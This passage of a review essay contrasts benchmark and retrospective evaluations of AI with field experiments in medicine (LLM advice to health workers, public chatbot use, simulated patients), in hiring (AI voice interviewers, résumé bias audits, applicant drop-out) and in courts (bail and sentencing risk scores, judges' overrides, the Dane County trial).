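Abaluck and colleagues read through the cases and found that much of the disagreement involved patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM often led health workers to add care for it, and the academics gave far more credit for this than the on-site physicians did. The academics had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks. The on-site physicians may have thought that the patient had come about something else or wouldn't keep taking the tablets. Neither view is obviously wrong, and only following the patients for years would show which plans did more good.

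The laboratory tests, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, showed little benefit from the LLM. Its comments led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which is useful, but also one that would have been positive. That one was the health worker's mistake, because the LLM had advised confirming the result before treating. Health workers also added 27 tests for anaemia, of which one (3.7%) was positive, while the study's broad screening found anaemia in about 11% of patients. Of the 15 urine tests they added, one was positive. Treatment for the three conditions didn't become noticeably more accurate.

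The tests also show that the on-site physicians were an imperfect standard, since they had not ordered tests for most of the patients with anaemia or urinary infections. But the tests cover only three illnesses, so they would not have detected better care for high blood pressure, and the study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon.

Abaluck and colleagues then used another LLM to compare each recommendation with the on-site physician's plan. The original LLM made 3.8 recommendations per patient, of which 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away and the rest would have done neither. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations. Of those they followed, 58% brought the plans closer, which is only slightly more than the 53% expected if they had chosen at random.

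One possible cause is that the LLM saw only what the health worker had recorded. If a health worker never asks about blood in the urine, neither the LLM nor someone reading the notes can tell that the patient had it. To test this, the researchers replaced the health worker's description of each patient with the physician's and ran the LLM again. Its advice about laboratory tests improved, but its advice overall hardly changed. Missing information therefore seems to explain only part of the problem, although the physicians' notes may have been incomplete too.

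The Kenyan and Nigerian tools and their users were different, so the Nigerian results don't prove that the better notes in Kenya came without better care. But they are a reason to treat grades based on notes as a proxy outcome. An LLM that comments on notes can easily make them more complete and consistent, and those qualities are much of what a reader can judge.

Grading documents makes more sense when the document is the product, as with a discharge summary. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports a comparison of 645 hospital discharge summaries drafted by GPT-4o mini with 649 written by clinicians. Reviewers checked them against the full records and gave 26% of the AI drafts and 45% of the clinicians' summaries a score of 3 or more for potential harm from missing or wrong information. This is good evidence that the AI wrote better summaries. But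 the comparison used only past admissions, so it can't show whether a tired doctor would catch the remaining errors before signing.

### Members of the public

Clinicians can at least recognise some bad advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied how people with no medical training use language models for medical advice. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten invented cases to act out, such as that of a student who develops a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

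Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or none of these. The control group could use any method they would normally use at home, and most searched the web or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

When the models received the full cases directly, they named at least one relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right course of action 56% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in at most 44.2%.

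The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of correctly naming a condition. If a third of the chatbot users' answers were right, about 47% of the control group's would be. The two did not clearly differ in choosing what to do, which matters more to a patient. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

Part of the gap between models and users may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, with no penalty for also naming wrong conditions. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average. A model that lists five has more chances of a match than a person who names one, even if both understand the case equally well. The scoring wouldn't explain why chatbot users did worse than the control group, though.

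The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 95% when given the full case. The researchers closely read a sample of 30 conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out important facts. In seven of those 16, the person added more later.

Leaving out one detail could greatly change the model's advice. Two participants told GPT-4o that the student had a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. One also mentioned that the pain had come on suddenly, and the model correctly advised seeking emergency care. It didn't ask the other participant how the headache started, as a doctor would have, and advised lying down in a dark room.

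People often didn't use the right answer even when it came up. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, 34% of which were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were relevant, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

Doctors can have similar trouble. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse than the AI alone.

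### Simulated patients

Recruiting 1,298 people is slow, so developers would like to use simulated participants instead. Bean and colleagues tried this by telling GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, giving it a case and letting it talk to each of the three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right action 57% of the time, considerably better than real people did.

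The simulation was too optimistic, and it mostly failed to show which cases people would find hard. When simulated patients scored 10 percentage points higher at choosing an action on one case than on another, real users scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated and real scores were unrelated. The simulated patients were also far too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one, while real people given the same case gave a mixture of answers.

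Exam scores were also a poor guide to how well people would do with the models' help. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases the models scored above 80% on these questions, while fewer than 20% of their users gave the right answer.

These results apply to one simple way of simulating patients. A simulation that left out symptoms as often as real people do, or that was built from real conversations, might predict much more.

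### Splitting the gap

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) uses Bean and colleagues' data to estimate how much each difference between the benchmark and real use contributes to the fall from 95% to 34%. The analysis changes one difference at a time.

| What the researchers measured | Relevant condition named | Loss |
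|---|---|---|
| Model reads the doctors' full case | 95% | |
| Model answers a single message written by a participant | 83% | 12 points |
| Model and participant have a longer conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| Participant gives the final answer | 34% | 30 points |

They call the first two losses "task" gaps, because a better benchmark could include messages from real people and longer conversations. The last is an "outcome" gap, which depends on what people do with the advice and can only be measured with an experiment. Since the task gaps total 31 points and the outcome gap is 30, they conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half of the combined gap.

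That split depends on the order of the steps. In the last row, participants kept 34 of every 64 correct suggestions, or 53%. If they would keep the same share however good the model's suggestions were, applying this loss first lowers the score from 95% to 50%. That is a loss of 45 points, which leaves 16 for the two task gaps. The same data can therefore support attributing either half or nearly three-quarters of the gap to people's decisions.

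Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the order affects individual contributions, but they say the total for the task gaps stays the same. That total stays the same only if both task changes come before the outcome change.

It may be more useful to estimate what each improvement would achieve. Under the same assumption, if people kept every correct suggestion but conversations stayed as they were, the score would rise from 34% to 64%, a gain of 30 percentage points. If conversations became as informative as the doctors' full case but people still kept only 53% of correct suggestions, the score would rise to 50%, a gain of 16 points. Doing both would gain 61 points, 15 more than the sum of the separate gains. Those 15 points require both improvements, so any split of the total between the two causes must decide how to assign them.

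These numbers are also somewhat uncertain. Bean and colleagues found that models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, slightly more than the 64% in the table. Using their average of about 69% would move 5 points from the task gaps to the outcome gap. The outcome gap is calculated as the remainder, so it also includes any effect of the scoring rule. Finally, the participants were acting out invented cases, although Raman and colleagues describe the experiment as a clinical trial with real patients. With real patients, the loss at each step might be larger or smaller.

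### Newer models, better interfaces and real patients

The three models that Bean and colleagues tested date from 2024, and the Kenyan trial also used GPT-4o. Current models are much more capable. But the older models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full case, so greater medical knowledge could raise that figure by at most 5 percentage points. They had more room to improve at choosing what to do, which they got right 56% of the time on their own.

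A newer model could help much more by being better at conversation. Asking how a headache started, or giving one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities, could reduce the largest losses. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether gains on medical benchmarks would carry over to real users. Their results are good evidence that a high exam score isn't enough, but much weaker evidence about how well people would do with a model available today.

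Their interface was also an empty chat box with no guidance on what to mention. A later experiment suggests that such guidance matters. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that Google offered to 5,960 adults through its health app. It compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of a structured agent that guides people step by step through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient, and about equally safe. People who used the structured agents more often said they felt prepared and knew what to ask.

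This is encouraging and consistent with the conversation failures in the British experiment, since a structured agent can ask for facts that people forget to mention. But the Google trial's outcomes were clinicians' ratings and users' impressions. In Nigeria, health workers and academic graders were also pleased with the LLM, while on-site physicians' assessments and laboratory tests showed little improvement. The Google trial also compared chatbots only with each other, so it can't show whether people would have been as well prepared with a web search.

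Using invented patients could bias the results in either direction. Someone acting out a case has all the relevant facts in writing, which ought to make them easier to pass on. A person who is ill may forget many of them, or be too frightened to type clearly. But real patients can feel where the pain is, and can answer questions that the script doesn't cover. They also have far more reason to concentrate than someone earning £2.25 for an online study.

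Some evidence from real patients is favourable. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports on a study at one hospital in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. With 98 patients, serious problems could still occur in up to about 3% of conversations. The study had no comparison group, and an interview that a physician supervises is much safer than one at home.

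*Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of people who used an AI symptom checker. The study examined what patients intended to do and the care they actually sought, and found less uncertainty and more appropriate use of health services. Symptom checkers often ask fixed questions instead of relying on users to volunteer information, so this result doesn't necessarily apply to an open-ended chatbot, but it is another reason to think that how a system collects information matters a great deal.

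Repeating the British experiment with current models would answer the objection that the models it tested are old. Bean and colleagues have published their cases, data and code, and paying the 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900. A developer would need to write some new cases, because the old ones may be in newer models' training data. It could also add a group that uses a structured interface, to test whether people need a better model or just better questions.

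## Field experiments in hiring

Employers use AI to rank résumés, interview applicants and grade their answers. Developers can test ranking and grading on stored applications. An AI interviewer is harder to test that way, because a stored transcript contains only answers to another interviewer's questions.

### Old applications and invented résumés

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrospective simulation by Li and colleagues of how several résumé-screening algorithms would have chosen among past applicants. In the simulation, the algorithms picked people with better hiring prospects than those recruiters chose. Such a simulation has to estimate how rejected applicants would have fared, which is the selective-labels problem again.

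Audits test whether a model treats equally qualified people differently. Researchers write résumés, change only the name or another sign of identity, and compare the scores. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five language models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. The models scored women higher than men with similar experience, education and skills, and scored Black men lower. They estimate that these differences could change otherwise similar candidates' chances of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

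Because the researchers assigned identities at random, this is good evidence that the scores depend on identity. The estimate about hiring is weaker, since it assumes an employer who hires everyone above a cut-off score. Real recruiters may ignore the score or change their minds after an interview. Because the applicants are invented, the study also can't show who would abandon an application, turn down an offer or do the job badly.

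### An AI interviewer in the Philippines

The recruitment company PSG Global Solutions hires customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. In 2025 it let two economists randomise who conducted its job interviews. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) is the latest report of the experiment, and an earlier version (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) includes the detailed counts. Their preregistered plan, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025), is dated 7 March 2025, the day the experiment began.

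Over three months the company received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. It assigned 40,103 of these to an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two. The agent followed the recruiters' interview guide and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the test results and the interview.

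| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |
| Started, among those offered a job | 64.7% | 68.0% | +5% |
| Stayed a month, among those who started | 82.0% | 81.9% | 0% |

The first three rows are the main results, and each is very unlikely to be due to chance. The last two rows follow from the same counts and show where the 17% came from. New staff interviewed by AI were no more likely to stay for a month, but there were more of them, mostly because recruiters made more offers. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* states that among people who started work, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay. That figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never turned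 up.

The extra offers seem to have been sound. If recruiters had lowered their standards, more of the people they chose would probably have dropped out, but slightly fewer did. The 2026 version adds that the hired workers were no less productive. Still, PSG could hire everyone who met its standard because its clients always needed staff. An employer with ten vacancies would hire ten people either way, so it might gain much less.

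Few of the recruiters surveyed predicted these results. The company surveyed 173 of its recruiters after the experiment had ended, when most of them had already evaluated AI interviews. 36% expected AI interviews to lead to fewer offers, 49% expected no difference and 15% expected more. On retention, 48% expected a fall and 13% a rise. Their experience may not have helped much, because the AI led to only about one extra offer per 100 applicants, which is hard to notice without a comparison group.

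### Why recruiters made more offers

Jabarian and Henkel argue that the AI collected better information. In 34,109 transcripts, its interviews covered 6.8 of 14 possible topics on average, compared with 5.5 in the recruiters' interviews. The AI's interviews also had more back-and-forth, which was associated with a higher chance of an offer in the recruiters' interviews. In the 2026 version, they call the AI's advantage "controlled variance". The agent interviews everyone in much the same way but still follows up on individual answers, so differences between interviewers are less likely to obscure differences between applicants.

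The transcripts support this only weakly. Recruiters ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living close enough to the office. The AI did so in about 7%. Ending interviews early lowers the average number of topics recruiters covered and makes long conversations a sign of a likely offer. Similar shares of interviews were comprehensive, 42% for the AI and 39% for the recruiters.

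Recruiters also relied less on the AI's interviews than on their own. Among applicants who came in person, a one-standard-deviation increase in the interview score raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points when the recruiter had done the interview and by 7 when the AI had. After an AI interview, recruiters gave more weight to the language test. The AI's interviews may still have given recruiters better information, but it would be odd for recruiters to respond by relying on them less.

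Recruiters in the human group also judged interviews they had conducted themselves, while those in the AI group judged interviews from a transcript and recording. People may judge an interview more harshly when they have just conducted it, regardless of who asks better questions. Having recruiters judge some of their colleagues' interviews would separate this effect from the effect of using an AI interviewer.

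Speed may also explain why more of those offered a job turned up. The AI could interview applicants as soon as they were free, and people in this labour market often apply to several agencies at once. But eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes from AI interviews, which offset some of the time saved.

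The gains came even though the agent had technical problems in 7% of its interviews and 5% of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG.

### Better shortlists for programming jobs

An employer can also use an AI interview to decide which applicants get a human interview. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments on micro1, a recruitment platform with which two of the researchers are affiliated. Applicants have a 30-to-40-minute interview with the platform's AI, which also gives programmers a short coding task and rates each skill in a report.

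In the first experiment, 1,108 people who had already completed the AI interview were randomly assigned to two groups. Recruiters saw the AI's report for one group and only a résumé and an automated résumé score for the other. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which group they came from. They passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it, a difference of 17.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 34). Each recruiter worked in only one group, so better recruiters in the AI group could explain part of the difference.

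In the second experiment, the AI interview was part of the application process for one junior programming job. The platform received 36,838 applications, and the researchers kept the 34,493 from people who had applied only once. The result depends on only 70 of these applicants, because recruiters shortlisted 35 from each group. Managers passed 19 of the 35 in the AI group and 12 of the 35 in the other, a difference of 20 percentage points but only seven candidates. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. Adjusting for differences between the candidates gives a larger and more convincing estimate of 26 points (p = 0.03).

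The AI group also started with nearly three times as many applicants, which made it easier to find 35 good ones. Aka and colleagues simulated this advantage in two ways, and it accounted for 4.5 of the 20 points in one simulation and none in the other.

Most of these hiring studies have no matching retrospective evaluation. Nobody had used stored interviews to forecast how many extra offers PSG's agent would produce, so there is no prediction to compare with the 12%. Aka and colleagues come closest, because they tested the same AI ratings on past candidates and on the finalists in their experiments. Among past candidates for junior jobs, adding the ratings to other information raised the AUROC for predicting who would pass the final interview from 0.62 to 0.79. Among the 140 finalists in the first experiment, it rose from 0.64 to 0.73, about half as much. The ratings might really have added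 less for the finalists, but 140 people are too few to be confident.

Passing a final interview is also a proxy outcome, and Aka and colleagues have no data on how well anyone did the job. PSG's results cover only a month of employment in entry-level jobs that paid about $280 to $435 a month. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that current voice AI is probably best suited to structured jobs with many applicants.

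### Managers who overrule a test

Managers can overrule a hiring test, just as judges can overrule a risk score. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examines the effects of such overrides at 15 companies that employed low-skilled service workers. The companies had introduced a job test at different times in different places, which created a natural experiment. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15% longer.

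Managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Managers who made more of these exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. If they had made the exceptions because they noticed something valuable in the interview that the test could not measure, their workers should have been at least as good. Companies also hired some of the green applicants later, after first passing them over, and these people tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants whom managers had preferred.

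This suggests that many of the exceptions were mistakes, at least if the goal was to keep staff. A manager may reasonably prefer an excellent worker who leaves after six months to a poor one who stays for two years. But a company that validated such a test on past hires would overestimate its benefit if it assumed managers would always follow the test.

### Who drops out

A hiring model can change who applies once it is in use, and a test on stored applications can't show this effect. Avery and colleagues advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. Some had only to click a link to confirm their interest, and 85% did. Others were invited to a live video interview, and 68% took part. The largest group had to record answers to set questions with no interviewer present, and 40% finished.

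The 85% is a generous baseline, because clicking a link takes no effort. The live interview is a fairer comparison, and the recorded interview lost 28 percentage points more of its applicants than the live one did. Only 94 people were in the live group, so the true difference could be anywhere from 18 to 38 points. The recording, rather than the AI, seems to have deterred applicants. Completion was 3 points lower among applicants told that an AI rather than a person would grade their answers, and that difference could be due to chance.

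Strong applicants dropped out as well as weak ones. Among applicants with résumé scores in the top tenth, 92% confirmed their interest when that was all they had to do, while 44% completed a recorded interview.

In a follow-up experiment, 606 people with relevant skills read an invitation to either a live or a recorded interview. Those who read the live invitation thought the employer had invited 21% of applicants, while those who read the recorded one thought it had invited 35%, so a recorded interview seemed to offer a lower chance of getting the job. Participants also rated the recorded interview less fair, 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8 for the live one.

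In a study by Avery and colleagues, women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to finish a recorded interview. A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters both graded the 1,019 completed interviews, and the AI gave women higher scores than the recruiters did. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the AI's scores. A test of the grading alone would have shown this benefit but not that women were less likely to finish the interview.

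The AI also gave Black and Hispanic applicants higher scores than the recruiters did. An employer who had read only the résumé audit might have expected the opposite, at least for Black men. The two results don't conflict, because the audit tested different models on written résumés, but employers can learn little about one hiring tool from an audit of another.

The AI's scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who, a year later, had found a new job or held a senior one. Avery and colleagues checked this on LinkedIn, which showed what had happened to applicants whether or not they would have made a shortlist. This largely avoids the selective-labels problem among people who finished the interview. But these outcomes measure success in the job market, which depends on other employers' preferences as well as on how well someone works.

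Even more people dropped out on micro1, where 75% of the applicants invited to the AI interview in the second experiment didn't complete it. Those who dropped out may have been less serious job-seekers. Five months later, 16% of them listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who completed the interview and failed it. Aka and colleagues also estimate that the interview took about 53 hours of applicants' time for every recruiter hour it saved.

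PSG did much better, though its 5% figure counts only people who refused to continue during the interview, not everyone who failed to complete one. Its calls lasted 10 to 20 minutes at most and replaced an interview with a person, whereas micro1's AI interview was an extra step before any human contact. Employers therefore can't assume from PSG's result that their own applicants will tolerate an AI interview.

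*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cites earlier studies in which automated interviews affected people's sense of fairness and control. At PSG, applicants rated fairness about the same whether an AI or a recruiter interviewed them, although they found the AI less natural. About 3% of those interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by recruiters. Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, so these figures may not represent all applicants.

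### How applicants adapt

Applicants also learn what a screening system rewards. In micro1's second experiment, 21% of those who completed the AI interview had listed a required skill on their résumé but showed no proficiency in it, according to the AI. An independent programmer who checked 60 of the interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's skill ratings. Each group had more than enough applicants with perfect résumé scores to fill all 35 interview places.

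A résumé-screening model can therefore do well on old applications but lose its value once applicants know which words to include. Language models make this tailoring easier, since anyone can ask one to rewrite a résumé to match an advertisement. AI interviews could lose their value in the same way. Most of PSG's applicants had no experience with AI interviewers, so the experiment can't show what would happen if applicants practised with a similar agent at home or used another AI to suggest answers during the call.

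Some employers may let applicants choose their interviewer, which gives applicants another way to act strategically. When PSG offered the choice, 78% of those who made one picked the AI. Convenience was probably a major reason, since the AI was available at any time. If an applicant didn't respond to the invitation, the AI called and asked them to choose, so some may have picked it because they were already on the phone with it.

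Those who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores, averaging 3.14 out of 6 for language compared with 3.37 for those who chose a person. A recruiter who knew this could treat choosing the AI as a bad sign. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Reshidi built from the experiment's data to explore the consequences:

- If employers ignore the choice, applicants pick the interviewer who makes them look better. More people get jobs, but some are poor matches, and employers lose out.
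- If employers use the choice without applicants knowing, they hire more accurately, at the expense of weaker applicants.
- If applicants know that employers use it, employers and strong applicants gain slightly, while weaker applicants are still worse off than if chance had assigned the interviewer.

The experiment didn't test these situations. About three-quarters of applicants were remote, and recruiters couldn't see whether these applicants had chosen the AI or been assigned to it. An employer could test the model's predictions by showing this information to a random half of its recruiters.

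## Courts and police: simulations, natural experiments and a randomised trial

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant has to wait for trial in jail. The judge can release them on a promise to return, or set cash bail, a sum that the defendant must deposit with the court to get out. Many courts give judges a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit a crime if released. The score is calculated from facts such as age and past convictions, and judges can overrule it.

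Simulations on old court records suggested that these scores could do a lot of good, but studies of courts that adopted them have mostly found small effects or none.

### A simulation from New York's records

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on past arrests in New York City and estimated what would have happened if its predictions had determined who was jailed. The model predicted whether a defendant would miss court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk.

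The records couldn't show what jailed defendants would have done if released (the selective-labels problem), so the researchers used contraction, the method described earlier that compares lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose lenient judges release 900 of every 1,000 defendants, of whom 135 miss court, while strict judges with similar cases release 800, of whom 110 miss court. The strict judges jail 100 more people and prevent 25 missed court dates. The algorithm instead jails the 100 people it ranks as riskiest among the 900 the lenient judges released. If the files show that 50 of those 100 missed court, the algorithm would have prevented twice as many missed dates as the strict judges while jailing the same number of people.

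The real algorithm also did better than the strict judges. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of AI in judicial decisions, gives the likely reason. When stricter judges jail more people, they pick them from the whole range of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest. A model trained only to imitate the judges also prevented more crime than the judges did. This suggests that judges are inconsistent, since a model that imitates them averages out the day-to-day variation in their decisions.

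The study's best-known figures come from another simulation, in which the algorithm re-ranked every defendant. "Crime" (here, mostly missed court dates) would fall by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the city could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. These figures assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar files, so they are too large if judges had good reasons, not shown in the files, for jailing people. The contraction results don't need this assumption, so the evidence that the algorithm ranks defendants better than judges do is stronger than the evidence for the size of the gain.

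### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky had used some kind of risk tool since the 1970s, but inconsistently. In 2011 a new law required judges to consider the tool's score and made release without secured cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the share of these defendants who were released before trial rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had always followed the default, it would have risen by 37 percentage points. Within a couple of years, the share had fallen below its original level.

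The typical Kentucky judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. Some judges did so for more than 70%, while others almost never did. Stevenson's longer study, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with the small increase in releases.

Virginia introduced a score for a different decision, the sentencing of people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud offences. The legislature wanted a tool to identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk, so that judges could divert them from prison or jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied the results with two natural experiments.

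The first compared offenders just above and just below the score's cutoff. Those just below it, whom the tool recommended for diversion, were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendations therefore influenced judges, although judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended.

The second compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the statewide roll-out in 2002. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, because judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. If this had put riskier people behind bars, reoffending should have fallen, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence of a fall. The version published in 2024 also reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Judges also seemed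 to use the score less over time.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The score raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

The New York simulation measures only crime, so it counts every lenient decision about a risky 19-year-old as a mistake. If the judge knew the risk and thought jail was wrong for someone that age, a better prediction wouldn't change the decision. Stevenson and Doleac expect this reluctance to jail young people to affect bail too, and conclude that earlier studies probably overestimated how often judges predict badly. That is plausible, but less clear for bail than for sentencing, because judges in many places are legally supposed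 to consider only risk when setting bail. Deliberate leniency towards the young could therefore still count as an error.

Strictly following the tool wouldn't have been an obvious improvement in Virginia either. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that the published Virginia paper estimates strict adherence would have had a favourable effect on the probability of incarceration, but would also have slightly increased reoffending and led to relatively longer sentences for young people.

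Weak prediction was another limit. Even a model that Stevenson and Doleac built explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. It could still sort many defendants into higher and lower risk, but judges may already have known much of what it showed. The researchers also checked whether prison made high-risk people more likely to offend later, which could have cancelled out the benefit, but found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

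Virginia's separate score for sex offenders had an effect that a simulation would probably not have predicted. The state designed it to permit longer sentences for high-risk offenders, and did not newly recommend shorter sentences for anyone. High scorers did get longer sentences, but low scorers' sentences fell by more, so sex offenders as a group spent less time in prison. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover, since a lenient judge could point to the score if the offender committed another crime.

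Judges' discretion also complicated forecasts about race. In the New York simulation, the algorithm could reduce both racial disparities and crime. But *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites earlier research which found that judges in Kentucky ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the gap. Stevenson, however, found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for regional trends. In Virginia the gap didn't change statewide, but it grew in the courts where the score had the most influence. The growth was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were harsher on them than on white defendants with the same score.

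### A tool that judges ignored

Pennsylvania's sentencing tool had even less influence. The legislature ordered its development in 2010, and courts began using it in July 2020. In between, the sentencing commission received more than 100 public submissions about it, most of them hostile, and removed the most controversial parts one by one.

The final version of the tool showed judges a message instead of a score: "Additional Information" if the offender's risk was low or high, and "NA" if it was in the middle. "Additional Information" was supposed to prompt the judge to order a background report, which might lead to an alternative sentence.

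Pruss interviewed 15 judges and eight other officials and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, calling it "useless" and "a waste of time". The 15 judges were 17% of those invited and probably knew more about risk tools than most, so other judges may have used the tool even less. The commission's early analysis also found no effect on sentencing.

An outside audit in 2019 had checked the tool's accuracy and fairness. It also projected that counties would become more consistent in how often they ordered background reports, based on the untested assumption that judges would order one whenever the tool recommended it. Some judges who supported risk assessment in general disliked this particular tool, so the cause wasn't simply distrust of algorithms. Local habits about ordering reports and poor communication with judges also played a part.

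### Judges who overrule the score

If judges often overrule a score, its benefit depends on whether they are right to. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had long received an algorithm's recommendations. It compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved alone at the same release rate. Holding the release rate fixed separates skill from leniency, since a judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court or face a new arrest.

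The comparison again requires an estimate of how the people whom judges jailed would have behaved if released. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct by 10% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see misconduct by 11%. Extending this trend in a straight line to a release rate of 100% gives 12%, the estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm released the whole group. Judges can be compared this way because cases reach them almost at random, but the estimate for full release is still an extrapolation. The results were similar with several methods of extrapolating.

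On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random ones. The 10% who did better than the algorithm also made fairer decisions.

The successful judges were much less likely than the rest to have worked in law enforcement, but they were no more experienced and didn't release more people. They seemed to make better use of facts that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, even though that arrest is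 almost no evidence about the next defendant.

Requiring judges to always follow the algorithm would therefore improve results for most judges in this city and worsen them for a few. But Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had advice with an algorithm alone. Their study can't show whether the advice helped the judges, because no group of judges worked without it.

### The Dane County trial

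A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, provided that missing comparison by testing the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system used in dozens of American jurisdictions. The PSA uses nine facts, mostly about criminal history, to score the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a high risk of violent crime. A local formula then turns these results into a recommendation about bail and supervision.

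The PSA's accuracy on past cases is modest. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) gives AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.68 and describes this range as "fair" to "good", which is generous for the lower end because 0.5 is no better than guessing. Officials have sometimes treated such results as proof that the tool works. *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* describes earlier validation studies as "demonstrating the tool's effectiveness" in one county, after which the state extended it to other counties. One of those studies, *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, used 22,387 past cases, but even a sample that large can't show whether judges decide better with the score.

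The Dane County trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. The judge received a printout with the scores and the recommendation if the case number ended in an even digit, and decided without them if it ended in an odd one. In both groups, the judge had a police account of the arrest and could hear from the lawyers.

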